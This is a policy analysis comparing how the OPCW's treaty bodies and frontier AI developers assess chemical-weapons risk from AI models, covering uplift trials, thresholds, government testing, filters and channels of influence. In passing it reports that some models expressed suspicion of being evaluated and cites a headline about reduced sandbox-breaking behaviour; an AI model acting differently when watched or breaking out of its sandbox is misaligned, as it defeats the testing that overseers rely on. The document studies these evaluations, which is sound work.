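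Chemistry has had less attention than biology. Meta tested its Llama 3 models in a controlled trial, reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two people with low or moderate skill had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with Llama 3 as well. Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3, even when it looked at the chemical scenarios separately. The trial is direct evidence about chemical weapons, but it tested only written plans, and developers have long since released more capable models.

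No published trial appears to have compared how novices do chemical laboratory work with and without a recent model. This gap is important because the obstacles the OPCW's working group emphasised, such as working out why a reaction has failed, arise in the laboratory.

Such a trial would be possible without anyone making a poison. Volunteers could try to make a harmless compound that requires similar techniques, and chemists who did not know which group each sample came from could measure its amount and purity. The organisers would have to show that the harmless compound was about as difficult to make as the poison. If it were too easy, both groups would succeed, and if it were too hard, almost everyone would fail, as in the biology trial.

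Anthropic's newer team exercises do not fill the gap either. For Mythos 5.2, participants had 16 hours to complete one of two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare earths. According to Anthropic's card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have completed the task in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

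These figures suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, but they are estimates, and there was no comparison group working without the model. The graders also gave no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so much of the time saved may have been on plans that would not work.

### What governments add

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests of frontier models, often before release. In May 2024 it reported that several models answered more than 600 private, expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 showed that the best models had overtaken PhD-level experts in both subjects.

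But these results are about knowledge. In the institute's most striking uplift result, which concerned biology, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The institute generally doesn't name the models in such published comparisons, so readers cannot use them to check a particular company's judgement about chemical risk. It also depends on developers for access, because no British law requires them to submit their models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the institute early access to the model behind Mythos 5.2, and also names two private evaluators, Frontier Design and METR.

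The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in January 2025. The draft recommends that developers describe likely threats before they build a model, plan how to manage them, measure the risk of misuse, and release the model only when they have managed that risk. An appendix covers chemical and biological misuse.

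NIST emphasized marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do. Measuring it requires a fair baseline, which changes as chatbots and free software improve. A developer that compares each model only with the previous generation might find a small increase every time, even if the total increase over several years is large. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

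The European Union has gone furthest towards making assessment compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to assess four risks in every case, including CBRN weapons. They define their own risk levels, bring in independent evaluators except in certain circumstances, and report to the AI Office.

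Companies have written compliance documents in response. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers the European code and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists CBRN among its systemic risks and takes account of guidance from the European Commission and the American government. But the European code sets no pass mark for chemistry and lists no chemical tests. A company could satisfy much of it with a combined assessment based almost entirely on biological evidence, unless the AI Office pressed for more.

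### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious objection is that developers assess their own models. They choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results, and they lose money if those results delay a release. According to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 update was an improvement, but the framework still relies on internal judgement with "limited external accountability".

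Anthropic says that it ran most of its tests of Mythos 5.1 in-house, and that findings from outside evaluators also contribute to its decisions on risk and release. Outsiders can also examine its published reasoning, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* does for Mythos 5.1. The review points out that because Anthropic already treats its models as having passed CB-1, its assessment now concentrates on whether they can replace or speed up experts. This makes sense for deciding on new safeguards, but it gives Anthropic less reason to find out how much a model helps a beginner with chemistry.

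Another complaint is that nobody outside the company knows what result would cross the threshold. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher score would have changed the decision, and called these judgements "a function of vibes". If each model looks only slightly better than the last, the company may never declare that the threshold has been crossed.

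Anthropic holds that automated tests are necessary but not sufficient, because they are short and bounded and cannot capture how people use a model in real research, so it also weighs what experts report. This is a fair reason to use judgement, particularly as several of the tests have become too easy. But a company can still state in advance which findings would count, such as a majority of chemists giving a score of 4, and explain any departure from those criteria.

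Some of the baselines are weak. Anthropic had no human comparison for its virus shell test and no group working without a model in its team exercises, and its chemists had to imagine what a web search would have provided. The company says getting the most out of a model is difficult and prone to error even for expert researchers, so an assessment can also understate the danger. A determined person working for months might find uses that a reviewer missed in a few days.

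Experts also test different versions from those the public uses. For Mythos 5.1, participants mostly used an earlier helpful-only version, which still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic thought this had little effect on its conclusions, though it said differences between the versions modestly reduced its confidence. The version 5.2 models more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than other recent Claude models did. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

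Unpublished detail is a harder problem in chemistry than in most subjects because experts' scenarios for a chemical attack could help an attacker, so it is reasonable to keep them private. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its regular review of dangers across all its models, and the *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what the company withholds. Anthropic could still publish how many chemists took part, how long they worked, what each scored and how the scenarios differed in difficulty without revealing anything about how to make a weapon, and government testers could check the details that stay private.

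A threshold protects people only if the safeguards behind it are switched on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic revised its February verdict downwards as a result. To its credit, the company reported the failure publicly, but outsiders had to rely on the company to find it.

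## How did the treaty bodies and AI developers frame the same risk differently?

The OPCW's advisers and AI developers both worry that someone will use software to make a chemical weapon they could not have made without it. Officials applying the Convention assess a chemical and what its owner intends to do with it, while developers assess a model and what it could help an attacker do. Much of this difference comes from what each side can change, but they also disagree about how much harm must be possible before anyone should act.

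### Point by point

The table gives the main differences. Its last column relies mostly on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out the company's thresholds and what it does when a model crosses them.

| | Treaty bodies | Frontier developers, chiefly Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What they judge | A chemical, its quantity and its owner's purpose | What a model can do for an attacker |
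| Whose conduct matters | States and, through national law, their residents and nationals | Users of the product, and anyone who steals the model |
| Baseline | None for the ban itself; for AI, a loose comparison with the past | What attackers could do with older tools or models |
| Evidence | Declarations, inspections and samples; for AI, published research and expert opinion | Question sets, expert ratings, agent tasks and a few trials |
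| Remedy | Inspection, prosecution and diplomatic pressure; for AI, monitoring, outreach and training | Filters, checks on users, protection against theft, delayed release |
| Benefits | Peaceful chemistry, for all member states | A reason to release a model, which the company weighs against the risk |
| Who sees the results | Governments, under confidentiality rules; the AI report is public | Staff and some outside reviewers; the public sees a redacted version |

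The Convention's general purpose criterion has no baseline for comparison, so a shell full of nerve agent is illegal whether its maker learned the method from a chatbot or an old textbook. AI developers look at what a chatbot adds, and help that a person could have found in the textbook adds nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a fixed baseline to judge help with new weapons. Anthropic's is a world in which the best AI models available are those of 2023.

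The working group's comparison was less specific. It wrote in the OPCW report that AI could lower barriers and save time, including for people with little training in chemistry, but did not say by how much or compared with which year.

The treaty bodies and AI developers also set very different thresholds for harm. Poisoning one person is enough to violate the Convention. Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero in November 2026, lists among Russia's violations the 2020 poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and the 2018 Novichok attack that led to Dawn Sturgess's death.

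Anthropic's thresholds concern catastrophes. For new weapons, that means events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. Few chemical weapons, if any, could do that, because a poison does not spread from one victim to the next as an infection does. All the gas attacks of the First World War killed about 90,000 people by the usual estimate. A model could therefore help a team design a new nerve agent without reaching the threshold that is supposed to cover new chemical weapons, and in practice that threshold applies almost entirely to biological weapons.

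The definition of the lower threshold, for known weapons, includes the phrase "serious potential for catastrophic damages" but no comparison with the pandemic. Anthropic's separate Usage Policy covers harms short of catastrophe, so using its models to plan the poisoning of one person would still break the company's rules.

Rivals' behaviour affects developers' commitments more than it affects obligations under the Convention. The Convention's ban is unconditional. A member government cannot lawfully keep a stockpile because its neighbour has one, and members are bound even though a few countries, including North Korea, have never joined. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for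 the whole industry. It may also defend a decision partly by arguing that other companies' models already pose much of the danger. If that argument plays a major role in a report, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees parts of its safety policy, must approve the report.

A government could not use this argument to excuse a breach of the Convention. But States Parties gave up their weapons together and accepted OPCW inspections, which give them some confidence that the others are complying. AI companies have no such agreement or inspectorate, and Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other developers are taking similar precautions.

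Both sides value what AI can do for chemistry, but they distribute its benefits differently. The working group's last two recommendations would benefit governments. Under Recommendation 15, the Secretariat would teach States Parties to recognise misuse, look after their data and use AI simulations to prepare for chemical accidents. Under Recommendation 16, countries with advanced AI would "twin" with countries that have less, offering training and technical help. According to the OPCW, participants in the Shanghai workshop also wanted wider access to AI technologies in general.

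Anthropic wants its models to do the world more good than harm, and says it will explain in its regular Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. A developing country that wanted a restricted model for its chemists would have no part in that decision, although at the OPCW it has the same vote as the United States.

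Each side also protects the secrets of those who supply its information. The OPCW's confidentiality rules allowed it to publish the total amount of Schedule 2 chemicals that countries traded in a year, but not how much of each chemical a particular country produced. Anthropic removes material from its Risk Reports for legal, commercial, safety and privacy reasons. It acknowledges each cut and gives at least 200 employees the full text.

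Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report has significant cuts and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The Trust can also request a review. Crossing a chemical weapons threshold does not trigger one, and the publication rules give governments no right to the full text. An OPCW member that wanted the detailed chemistry results would have to ask the company.

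### One case, three offices

Suppose someone uses a free online tool to look for a way to make a toxic chemical that is not on any of the Convention's Schedules, and the tool suggests a method. The person has not yet bought or made anything.

The OPCW would probably never find out, because states do not declare what people type into software. If a government or the tool's owner reported the case, the Secretariat would want to know whether the chemical existed, how much there was and what it was for. At this stage there would be nothing to sample. If the OPCW had carried out the working group's recommendations, staff could add the tool to their list of vendors, explain the danger to the company, and use the case to improve the warning signs they share with governments. They could also check whether the method avoids every chemical on the Schedules, which would matter to all members. They could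 not make the company change the tool or search the user's home.

The person's own government might be able to do both. Its National Authority would probably pass the case to the police, who would ask who the person was, where they worked, and whether they had tried to buy materials or equipment. The police would also need to know whether national law made preparation a crime, or only possession. If the person developed pesticides for a living, a call to the employer might settle the matter. If not, the police could seek any records the tool's company had kept, which would be easier if the company was in the same country.

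Prosecutors might not have a suitable offence to charge in some of the 29 States Parties that had not reported adopting laws to implement the Convention. The OPCW says its Secretariat is studying whether AI could check draft national laws against the organisation's initial measures. That could help governments close such gaps before a case arises.

A frontier developer would first ask whether it had made the tool. If another company had, the developer would have nothing to fix. Unless it measured against a fixed past baseline, it might even decide that its own model added less than it had thought, because people could get the same help elsewhere. If the tool was the developer's own chatbot, staff would check how the request got past the filters, how much the answer added, and how much damage the chemical could do. They could then block the user and adjust the filters.

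Anthropic has also planned for models that could help create new weapons. It would identify the most worrying uses of these models, recommend how to detect and respond to such threats early, and share both with policymakers. The information could then reach the police or the OPCW, although Anthropic names neither.

If a journal had already published the method, the developer would see little or no uplift, but the police would be just as interested in why the person wanted it. If the person worked for a secret government programme, the developer might see only a competent chemist asking technical questions, but the case would become far more serious for the OPCW. Another State Party could request a challenge inspection, and the Executive Council could take up the matter.

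A chatbot's filters might block an honest toxicologist whose work is lawful under the Convention. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. To choose them, it has to judge people's purposes, much as an inspector does, but without visiting their laboratories.

If the person had downloaded the tool and run it at home, the three offices probably wouldn't notice. The first sign they could see might be an order for materials or a job sent to a cloud laboratory.

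### Where the two sides agree

Treaty bodies and AI developers describe the danger in similar words, as do government officials, so the contrast is easy to exaggerate. In October 2026 Cassandra Simmons-Brown, the acting head of the Pentagon's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence programmes, told a London conference on destroying chemical weapons that AI, automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones were "rapidly lowering traditional barriers to chemical weapon acquisition and use", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*.

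Both sides also consider human skill a major obstacle. The working group wrote about tacit knowledge, and Anthropic calls scarce expertise "currently the primary barrier" to developing new chemical and biological weapons. The group also lists precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains as obstacles. If expertise is what stops most people, a model that supplies it could greatly increase the risk, but the increase would be much smaller if they then failed to obtain the materials. The importance of each obstacle may also differ between chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic's statement covers together.

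The working group did not reject the developers' methods either. It listed "red-flag" tests before release as a possible precaution for companies that sell synthesis-planning software. In the OPCW report, it also described the Frontier Model Forum's concern that general-purpose models could make chemical weapons easier to design, and did not dispute that concern.

The group focused on specialised software largely because of its instructions. The Director-General gave it six technical areas, none of which covered advice from chatbots to would-be attackers. He did ask about warning signs of misuse and existing safeguards, so the group could have said more about frontier models. But it also accepted that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. A developer, by contrast, can change its model quickly but cannot inspect a factory, ask a government to explain itself or stop a supplier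 from filling an order.

Their positions on governance differ less than their methods do. The working group thought the OPCW could contribute to certification standards meant to prevent the misuse of AI in chemistry. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide whether every frontier developer has made a good enough case for safety, and that auditors or standards organisations could do some of this work sooner. Such auditors would need to know what good chemical safeguards look like, and the OPCW would be an obvious source of advice. However, the group's formal recommendations do not include certification. Recommendation 3 only calls for stronger relations with organisations whose work fits the OPCW's mandate, including those working on AI ethics and safety.

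The treaty bodies and AI developers seem to differ over which attackers matter most. Britain told the Conference in November that "the gravest threat to the Convention is Russia". It thought AI could change the risks of proliferation and wanted the OPCW to prepare before the 2028 Review Conference, but it spent much more of its speech on Russia, Syria and Sudan. The developers' thresholds mainly concern people who do not yet have chemical weapons.

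The historical record supports the British emphasis. Governments have carried out most of the large chemical attacks, and Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the best-known attack by a non-state group, on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had trained chemists and plenty of money. Developers can fairly reply that past attacks are weak evidence of what untrained people could do with tools that did not exist then.

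### What the treaty bodies leave out

The treaty bodies have no measure of how much a model helps someone make a chemical weapon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raised a beginner's chance of success from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The working group could truthfully say that AI had lowered a barrier, but it could say the same if the chance had risen to one in ten, and governments ought to respond very differently to the two cases. Without even a rough estimate, the Secretariat will find it hard to decide whether to spend its scarce money on lists of software vendors, more inspectors, or checks on people buying precursors. It also could not tell whether a vendor's new safeguards had made much difference.

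The best defense of the OPCW is that the ban does not depend on such an estimate. Making a chemical weapon is a crime in most member states no matter how much help the maker had, and controls on materials work wherever the plan came from. Test results might also be out of date by the time 193 governments had discussed them. The OPCW's scientists are experts in chemical weapons rather than in testing AI, so building a laboratory for frontier models would be expensive.

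This is a good reason for the OPCW not to copy the developers' testing programmes, but a weaker reason not to use their results or ask for better ones. The Secretariat could tell developers which stages of chemical work people have failed at in the past and invite them to test those stages with harmless substitutes. The practical exercises in Recommendation 2 could also produce some evidence, although the group proposed them for automated laboratories.

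### What the developers leave out

Developers' thresholds barely cover state programmes. Anthropic mentions users backed by leading states only when discussing AI that could automate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development, and for now it tests for that ability only in AI research. Its threshold for new weapons involves a well-resourced team, which it describes as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. A small government programme could fit that description, but the threshold also requires a weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19.

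A developer can reply that a government with experienced weapons chemists gains little from a chatbot, and that judging governments is the OPCW's job. This is convincing for a country that already has nerve agents, though less so for one with money and ambition but few specialists. Developers' protection against theft would help only if such a government tried to steal the model instead of subscribing to it.

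The thresholds also exclude specialised chemistry software, since developers set them for their own general-purpose models. Developers can reasonably say that they cannot test products they do not sell, and that a beginner is more likely to use a chatbot than a program written for chemists. But the two kinds of software increasingly work together. The working group wrote that AI agents can already coordinate several stages of chemical work, and an agent could use a synthesis planner for someone who would not understand its output. Testing the chatbot and the planner separately could miss what a user can do with both. Developers could address this by giving their models access to such software during tests.

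Developers leave out the right of states to peaceful chemistry, and this omission is the hardest to judge. They consider benefits, but treat access as something a company grants. Their best defence is that the Convention's promises bind governments, and that no company owes its product to anyone. They can also argue that a narrow filter blocks very little of chemistry, and that people who need more can apply for access.

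How well that works depends on who gets through the vetting. A large European drug company can easily show what it does, while a small university laboratory in a country with weaker institutions may have more trouble doing so. If such laboratories were often refused, safeguards against chemical weapons would widen the technological divide that worried participants in Shanghai. Developers could help settle this by publishing how many chemists apply for exemptions, from which countries, and how many they turn down.

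## Did the treaty bodies shape how frontier AI is assessed?

AI developers were already testing frontier models for chemical weapons risk while the OPCW was still working out how to study AI, so the OPCW cannot have started the practice. It could still have changed how they tested, through its staff's contacts, its published advice or the text of the Convention.

If the treaty bodies did shape how frontier AI is assessed, a developer or government institute would have changed a test, threshold or filter after the OPCW addressed the subject, and someone involved would probably have had contact with OPCW staff or advisers. The new version would contain something characteristic of the Convention, such as the Schedules or a concern with poisonings that kill one or two people. Dates alone prove little, because the OPCW and the organizations assessing AI both did so much between 2023 and 2026 that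 almost anything one did came within months of something the other did.

The Convention's text could also have influenced how frontier AI is assessed without the OPCW's help. The Schedules are public, so a programmer can copy them without knowing that the OPCW has advisers on AI.

### Which side moved first

In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The Scientific Advisory Board had held a workshop on AI-assisted chemistry in June 2022, but it was about software for chemists. The Board's full assessment reached States Parties in February 2023.

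Andrew White, a chemist at the University of Rochester and one of OpenAI's outside experts, linked GPT-4 to chemistry software, including a synthesis planner, to see what the combination could do. In 2025, the OPCW's working group discussed language models that use other tools.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that they would test new models for several dangers, including chemical risks. Two months earlier, the Convention's Review Conference had ended without agreeing on anything about AI.

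| Date | Frontier developers and governments | OPCW and its advisers |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 after expert testing | Board advises the OPCW to monitor AI-assisted chemistry |
| July–December 2023 | Companies make promises to the White House; Anthropic and OpenAI publish their first safety frameworks | |
| April–May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its first framework; Britain's institute reports results on chemistry questions | Expert meeting in The Hague; Board recommends a working group |
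| October 2024 | | Rabat conference |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind extends its biological thresholds to all CBRN weapons | Working group is in its second month |
| March 2026 | | Working group reports |
| April–May 2026 | Google DeepMind and Anthropic revise their thresholds | |

Google DeepMind's addition of chemical thresholds in February 2025 looks most like a response to the OPCW, but the company may instead have been catching up with OpenAI, which had used the wider CBRN category since December 2023. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had thresholds for biological threats but none for chemical ones. Between the two versions, the engineer in charge of its CBRN tests took part in the Rabat conference, though her job already covered chemical weapons by then.

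The spring 2026 revisions came soon after the working group's report, and Google DeepMind could have known the findings early because it had an employee in the group. Anthropic's revision, however, does not resemble the group's advice. The group had worried about people with little training in chemistry, while Anthropic's new wording was about teams that could do without a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also kept its focus on catastrophic harm.

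### The people the OPCW met

The AiXist Consortium lists Accenture, IBM and Google DeepMind among the companies at the April 2024 expert meeting, which only ten outside experts attended. Accenture's representative may have been Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, who works at the consultancy and later chaired the working group. According to the consortium, the participants explored how AI affects verification, analysis and assistance. These are the OPCW's own tasks, which do not include testing frontier models.

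Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind chaired the first technical session at Rabat. The conference programme, the OPCW's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Advancing the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024), describes her as the head engineer "developing and running CBRN evaluations of large language models". She was therefore one of the people the OPCW would have needed to persuade to change such tests.

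The organisers gave Iljazi a session on new uses of AI in chemistry, with speakers from IBM, the synthesis-software company Chemical.AI and four other organisations. She was not on the panel about AI governance or the one about AI's challenges to the Convention, whose speakers were a Russian diplomat, an Australian defence scientist, a South Korean chemist and the OPCW's Director of Verification. OpenAI and Anthropic had no speakers, moderators or rapporteurs in any session. During breaks, delegates could have asked Iljazi about her tests, but the formal programme gave her little opportunity to explain them or hear objections.

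Google DeepMind, a frontier AI developer, had a larger role in the working group through Michael Kuiper, who led the subgroup on synthesis and automation. That subgroup wrote many of the group's findings on misuse. Kuiper had spoken at Rabat as a scientist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, but he is listed among the group's members as an employee of Google DeepMind. In June 2025 he also contributed to a discussion of available language-model tools, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025).

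The annexes to the OPCW report name 14 invited speakers, six of them from companies: Google DeepMind, IBM, the chip-maker NVIDIA, two sellers of synthesis-planning software and a pharmaceutical firm. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart appears among the members or speakers. Anthropic's only visible role was making the language model that members used for drafting. The member closest to an AI safety institute was Tongning Wu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry that also tests AI systems.

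Iljazi's talk to the group in April 2025 was the best opportunity for the OPCW's advisers to influence a developer's methods. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), she set out the questions her team uses to define risk factors, identify capability thresholds and judge whether an attacker could carry out particular steps. She said that the best models had made particular progress in biology, and ended by inviting members to contribute to wider work on AI safety.

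If any of the group's chemists accepted the invitation, their advice may have changed individual tests without appearing in a published framework. They could, for example, have pointed out test questions that were too easy.

At least three former OPCW officials also took part in the Rabat conference:

- Jonathan Forman, the OPCW's first science policy adviser, now works at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy.
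- Marc-Michael Blum, who ran the OPCW's laboratory and led its missions to Salisbury and Amesbury in 2018, is now a consultant.
- Irakli Beridze, who worked for the OPCW earlier in his career, heads a United Nations centre on AI and robotics that deals mainly with crime and justice.

Their biographies in the programme mention no work for AI developers. Beridze brought his OPCW experience to AI governance at the United Nations, but his centre does not set developers' thresholds.

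### Ideas that travelled to The Hague

There is much better evidence of ideas moving from AI governance to the OPCW than in the other direction. The working group took one of its four suggested warning signs, anonymised access to software for sensitive tasks, from draft guidance by the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. The institute issued the draft in January 2025, the month the group started work.

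The group's suggestion that software vendors run red-flag tests came from a paper on biological AI models by Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues. One co-author, Robert MacKnight of Carnegie Mellon University, had met the OPCW's staff and advisers at Rabat several months before the paper came out, as rapporteur for the session that Iljazi chaired. He had also helped to develop a chemistry agent based on GPT-4, which his team described in *Nature* in 2023. The staff and advisers may have found the paper through him or through an ordinary literature search, but in either case the method came from AI safety research.

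The OPCW had asked for this kind of help, since the Director-General's questions to the working group covered existing safeguards and governance frameworks.

A scientific working group normally lists its sources, so this borrowing is easy to see in its footnotes. A company has less reason to cite sources in a safety policy, so a developer that borrowed from the OPCW might not mention it.

The content of the thresholds is stronger evidence against influence by the treaty bodies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define their thresholds without relying on the Schedules or the general purpose criterion. A company that had developed its thresholds with OPCW experts would also have had good reasons to separate chemical from biological weapons, because the materials, equipment and likely number of victims differ. The companies could still have asked for OPCW advice and rejected it.

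### The Schedules inside a chemistry program

The Convention's clearest influence on AI comes from its lists of chemicals. *ChemCrow*, published by Andres Bran, Sam Cox and colleagues in April 2023, described a program that connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools so that it could search the literature, plan syntheses and send instructions to an automated laboratory. The program included a check for chemical weapons.

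The program compared a requested molecule with the Convention's Schedules and with a list of weapons precursors from the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate their export controls. If it found no exact match, it calculated how closely the molecule's structure resembled those on the lists and warned the user about close relatives. The check was designed to run before the program planned a synthesis, so that it could stop a dangerous request early.

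Scientists needed only a public document to screen an AI agent's work against the Schedules. They were doing so 18 months before the Rabat conference and three years before the OPCW's working group suggested that vendors consider filters for prohibited chemicals.

*ChemCrow* also connects people who have worked with OpenAI and the OPCW. White, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, co-wrote it with researchers at IBM's research laboratory in Switzerland, where Teodoro Laino leads work on AI for chemistry. Laino spoke twice at Rabat and addressed the working group in April 2025. IBM had helped build an agent that checks chemicals against the Schedules before he advised the OPCW, so he is more likely to have brought the idea to The Hague than to have learned it there.

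The Schedules have drawbacks as a filter because governments wrote them to guide inspections. They omit chlorine, for example, and a filter that blocked every question about the industrial chemicals in Schedule 3 would frustrate safety officers and students. Some entries also describe whole families of compounds, so a program has to recognise members that the list does not name. The similarity check in *ChemCrow* partly solves this problem, but structural similarity is only a rough guide to toxicity.

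*ChemCrow* was an academic project whose filter controlled what one program would do, which is different from a developer assessing how dangerous a model is. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their products to develop chemical weapons, and they may use the Schedules to help enforce that rule. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because the companies keep many details of their filters private for security reasons.

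### Summits and institutes

The OPCW could also have influenced developers through the international meetings where governments and AI companies discuss safety. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and summits in Seoul and Paris followed. The working group's account of these meetings mentions no OPCW delegation, although it records the Director-General's speech in Berlin and the OPCW's own conference in Rabat. The group thought the OPCW should join such discussions, particularly on CBRN matters, and "proactively communicate its interest, mandate, and approach to AI", which suggests that the OPCW was not yet a regular participant in AI governance. The group did not expect the OPCW to have "a seat at every table".

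The 28 countries and the European Union that signed the Bletchley Declaration expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology but did not single out chemistry. All of those countries except Israel belong to the OPCW. A government's AI officials and its chemical weapons officials often work in different ministries, so the OPCW's concerns may not reach an AI summit that its members attend.

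The summits also led to an international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were nine countries and the European Union. The OPCW could attend its meetings as a guest or send advice through a member, but it would not decide how the institutes test models.

In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first of a separate series of summits, on responsible military AI, in The Hague, where the OPCW is based. Those meetings concern how armed forces use AI, so attending them would have given the OPCW little contact with the people who test chatbots for dangerous knowledge.

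### National governments as the likelier channel

Governments probably had more influence than the OPCW on how American developers assess chemical risk. The White House asked the companies for promises in July 2023, and that October President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI could help someone develop or produce CBRN weapons. He told the department to consult experts from the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, universities and independent model evaluators, but named no international organisation among them.

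Homeland Security dated its report 26 April 2024, three days after the OPCW's expert meeting ended and almost a month before the Secretariat sent States Parties its takeaways. The meeting is therefore very unlikely to have affected the report. The department's officials could have read the Board's 2023 assessment, but they could also ask American weapons specialists and the developers. The working group later cited the American report, so the documented borrowing is again by the OPCW.

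Also in October 2023, the International Security Advisory Board, which independently advises the US State Department, reported on what AI meant for arms control, non-proliferation and verification. These subjects are closer to the OPCW's work than to a company's tests. A year later Mallory Stewart, who led the department's arms control bureau, gave a keynote speech at Rabat, and the United States helped fund the working group. American diplomats therefore had several ways to bring their government's thinking on AI to the OPCW. They could also have taken the OPCW's concerns back to Washington, but had less need to because the White House had been pressing companies on chemical risk since 2023.

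In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up a task force to test models for national security risks, including chemical ones. The Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories joined. People like Forman, who worked at one of the department's laboratories and had run the OPCW's science reviews, are a possible link between the OPCW and this testing. In that case, their knowledge would have reached developers through an American agency, and the test results might not show the OPCW's influence.

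Britain could draw on its own expertise at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, one of the OPCW's Designated Laboratories. A British institute that wanted to know how chemists make nerve agents could ask the laboratory's staff, who can discuss secret work more freely with colleagues in the same government than with an international body of 193 members.

The Convention may still have influenced AI assessment indirectly. Government chemists have worked with its definitions, inspections and laboratory standards since 1997, and they may apply what they learned when they advise on AI. But they would know a great deal about nerve agents even if the OPCW had never studied AI, so their advice would be poor evidence that the OPCW's recent work on AI had changed anything.

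Developers can also share methods through the Frontier Model Forum and copy the wording of each other's published thresholds. This could explain why their frameworks resemble each other more than they resemble the Convention.

### What private contacts could hide

The public record would not show some kinds of influence. Anthropic published its chemists' scores but not their names, and companies have good security reasons to protect people who know how to make chemical weapons. Former OPCW inspectors would be obvious candidates for assessment work. The Secretariat limits how long staff can stay and hires new inspectors every year, so experienced ones regularly leave and look for other jobs. One of them could have written test scenarios for a developer without the OPCW knowing.

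Kuiper and Iljazi could also have taken ideas from the working group back to Google DeepMind. A colleague might have changed an evaluation question after hearing that a supposedly difficult step was routine, or added one about remote laboratories. Published frameworks rarely include changes this small, so not finding them there is only weak evidence that they didn't happen.

Secrecy is less useful for explaining the thresholds, because companies publish them. Their main ideas (help to an attacker, catastrophic harm, stronger safeguards) were in place before the OPCW's 2024 expert meeting. The OPCW is more likely to have affected a few test questions than the definition of a dangerous model. If a former inspector wrote some of those questions, they would reflect that person's experience. Unless the inspector had drawn on the OPCW's advice on AI, the questions would not show that the advice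 had reached a developer.

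## Could the Convention reach AI developers, and do its members want it to?

The Convention binds states, so it can reach an AI developer only through a government. A company that releases a dangerous model does not itself breach the treaty, although it may break a national law that implements it. Governments can use the Convention as a reason to regulate developers, but its text does not oblige them to test or license AI models. Members have expressed interest in AI at the OPCW but very little demand for such an obligation.

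### Could releasing a model count as assistance?

Article I forbids states to assist anyone, "in any way", with an activity the Convention prohibits. That phrase does not limit assistance to chemicals, equipment or money, so advice or software could also count.

The act would first have to be attributable to a state. The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that drafts rules for the United Nations, set out the usual test in 2001. A state is responsible for what its own officials and agencies do, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Allowing a company to sell a product does not make the company's conduct the state's. If a private American developer released a chatbot that later helped a poisoner, the release would not be an act of the United States.

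Government laboratories, by contrast, are part of the state. Two of them, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the Korea Military Academy, won money in the OPCW's AI Research Challenge. If either put a toxicity model on the internet, its state would have published it. Publication alone would be lawful, since both work on protection against chemical weapons, which the Convention permits.

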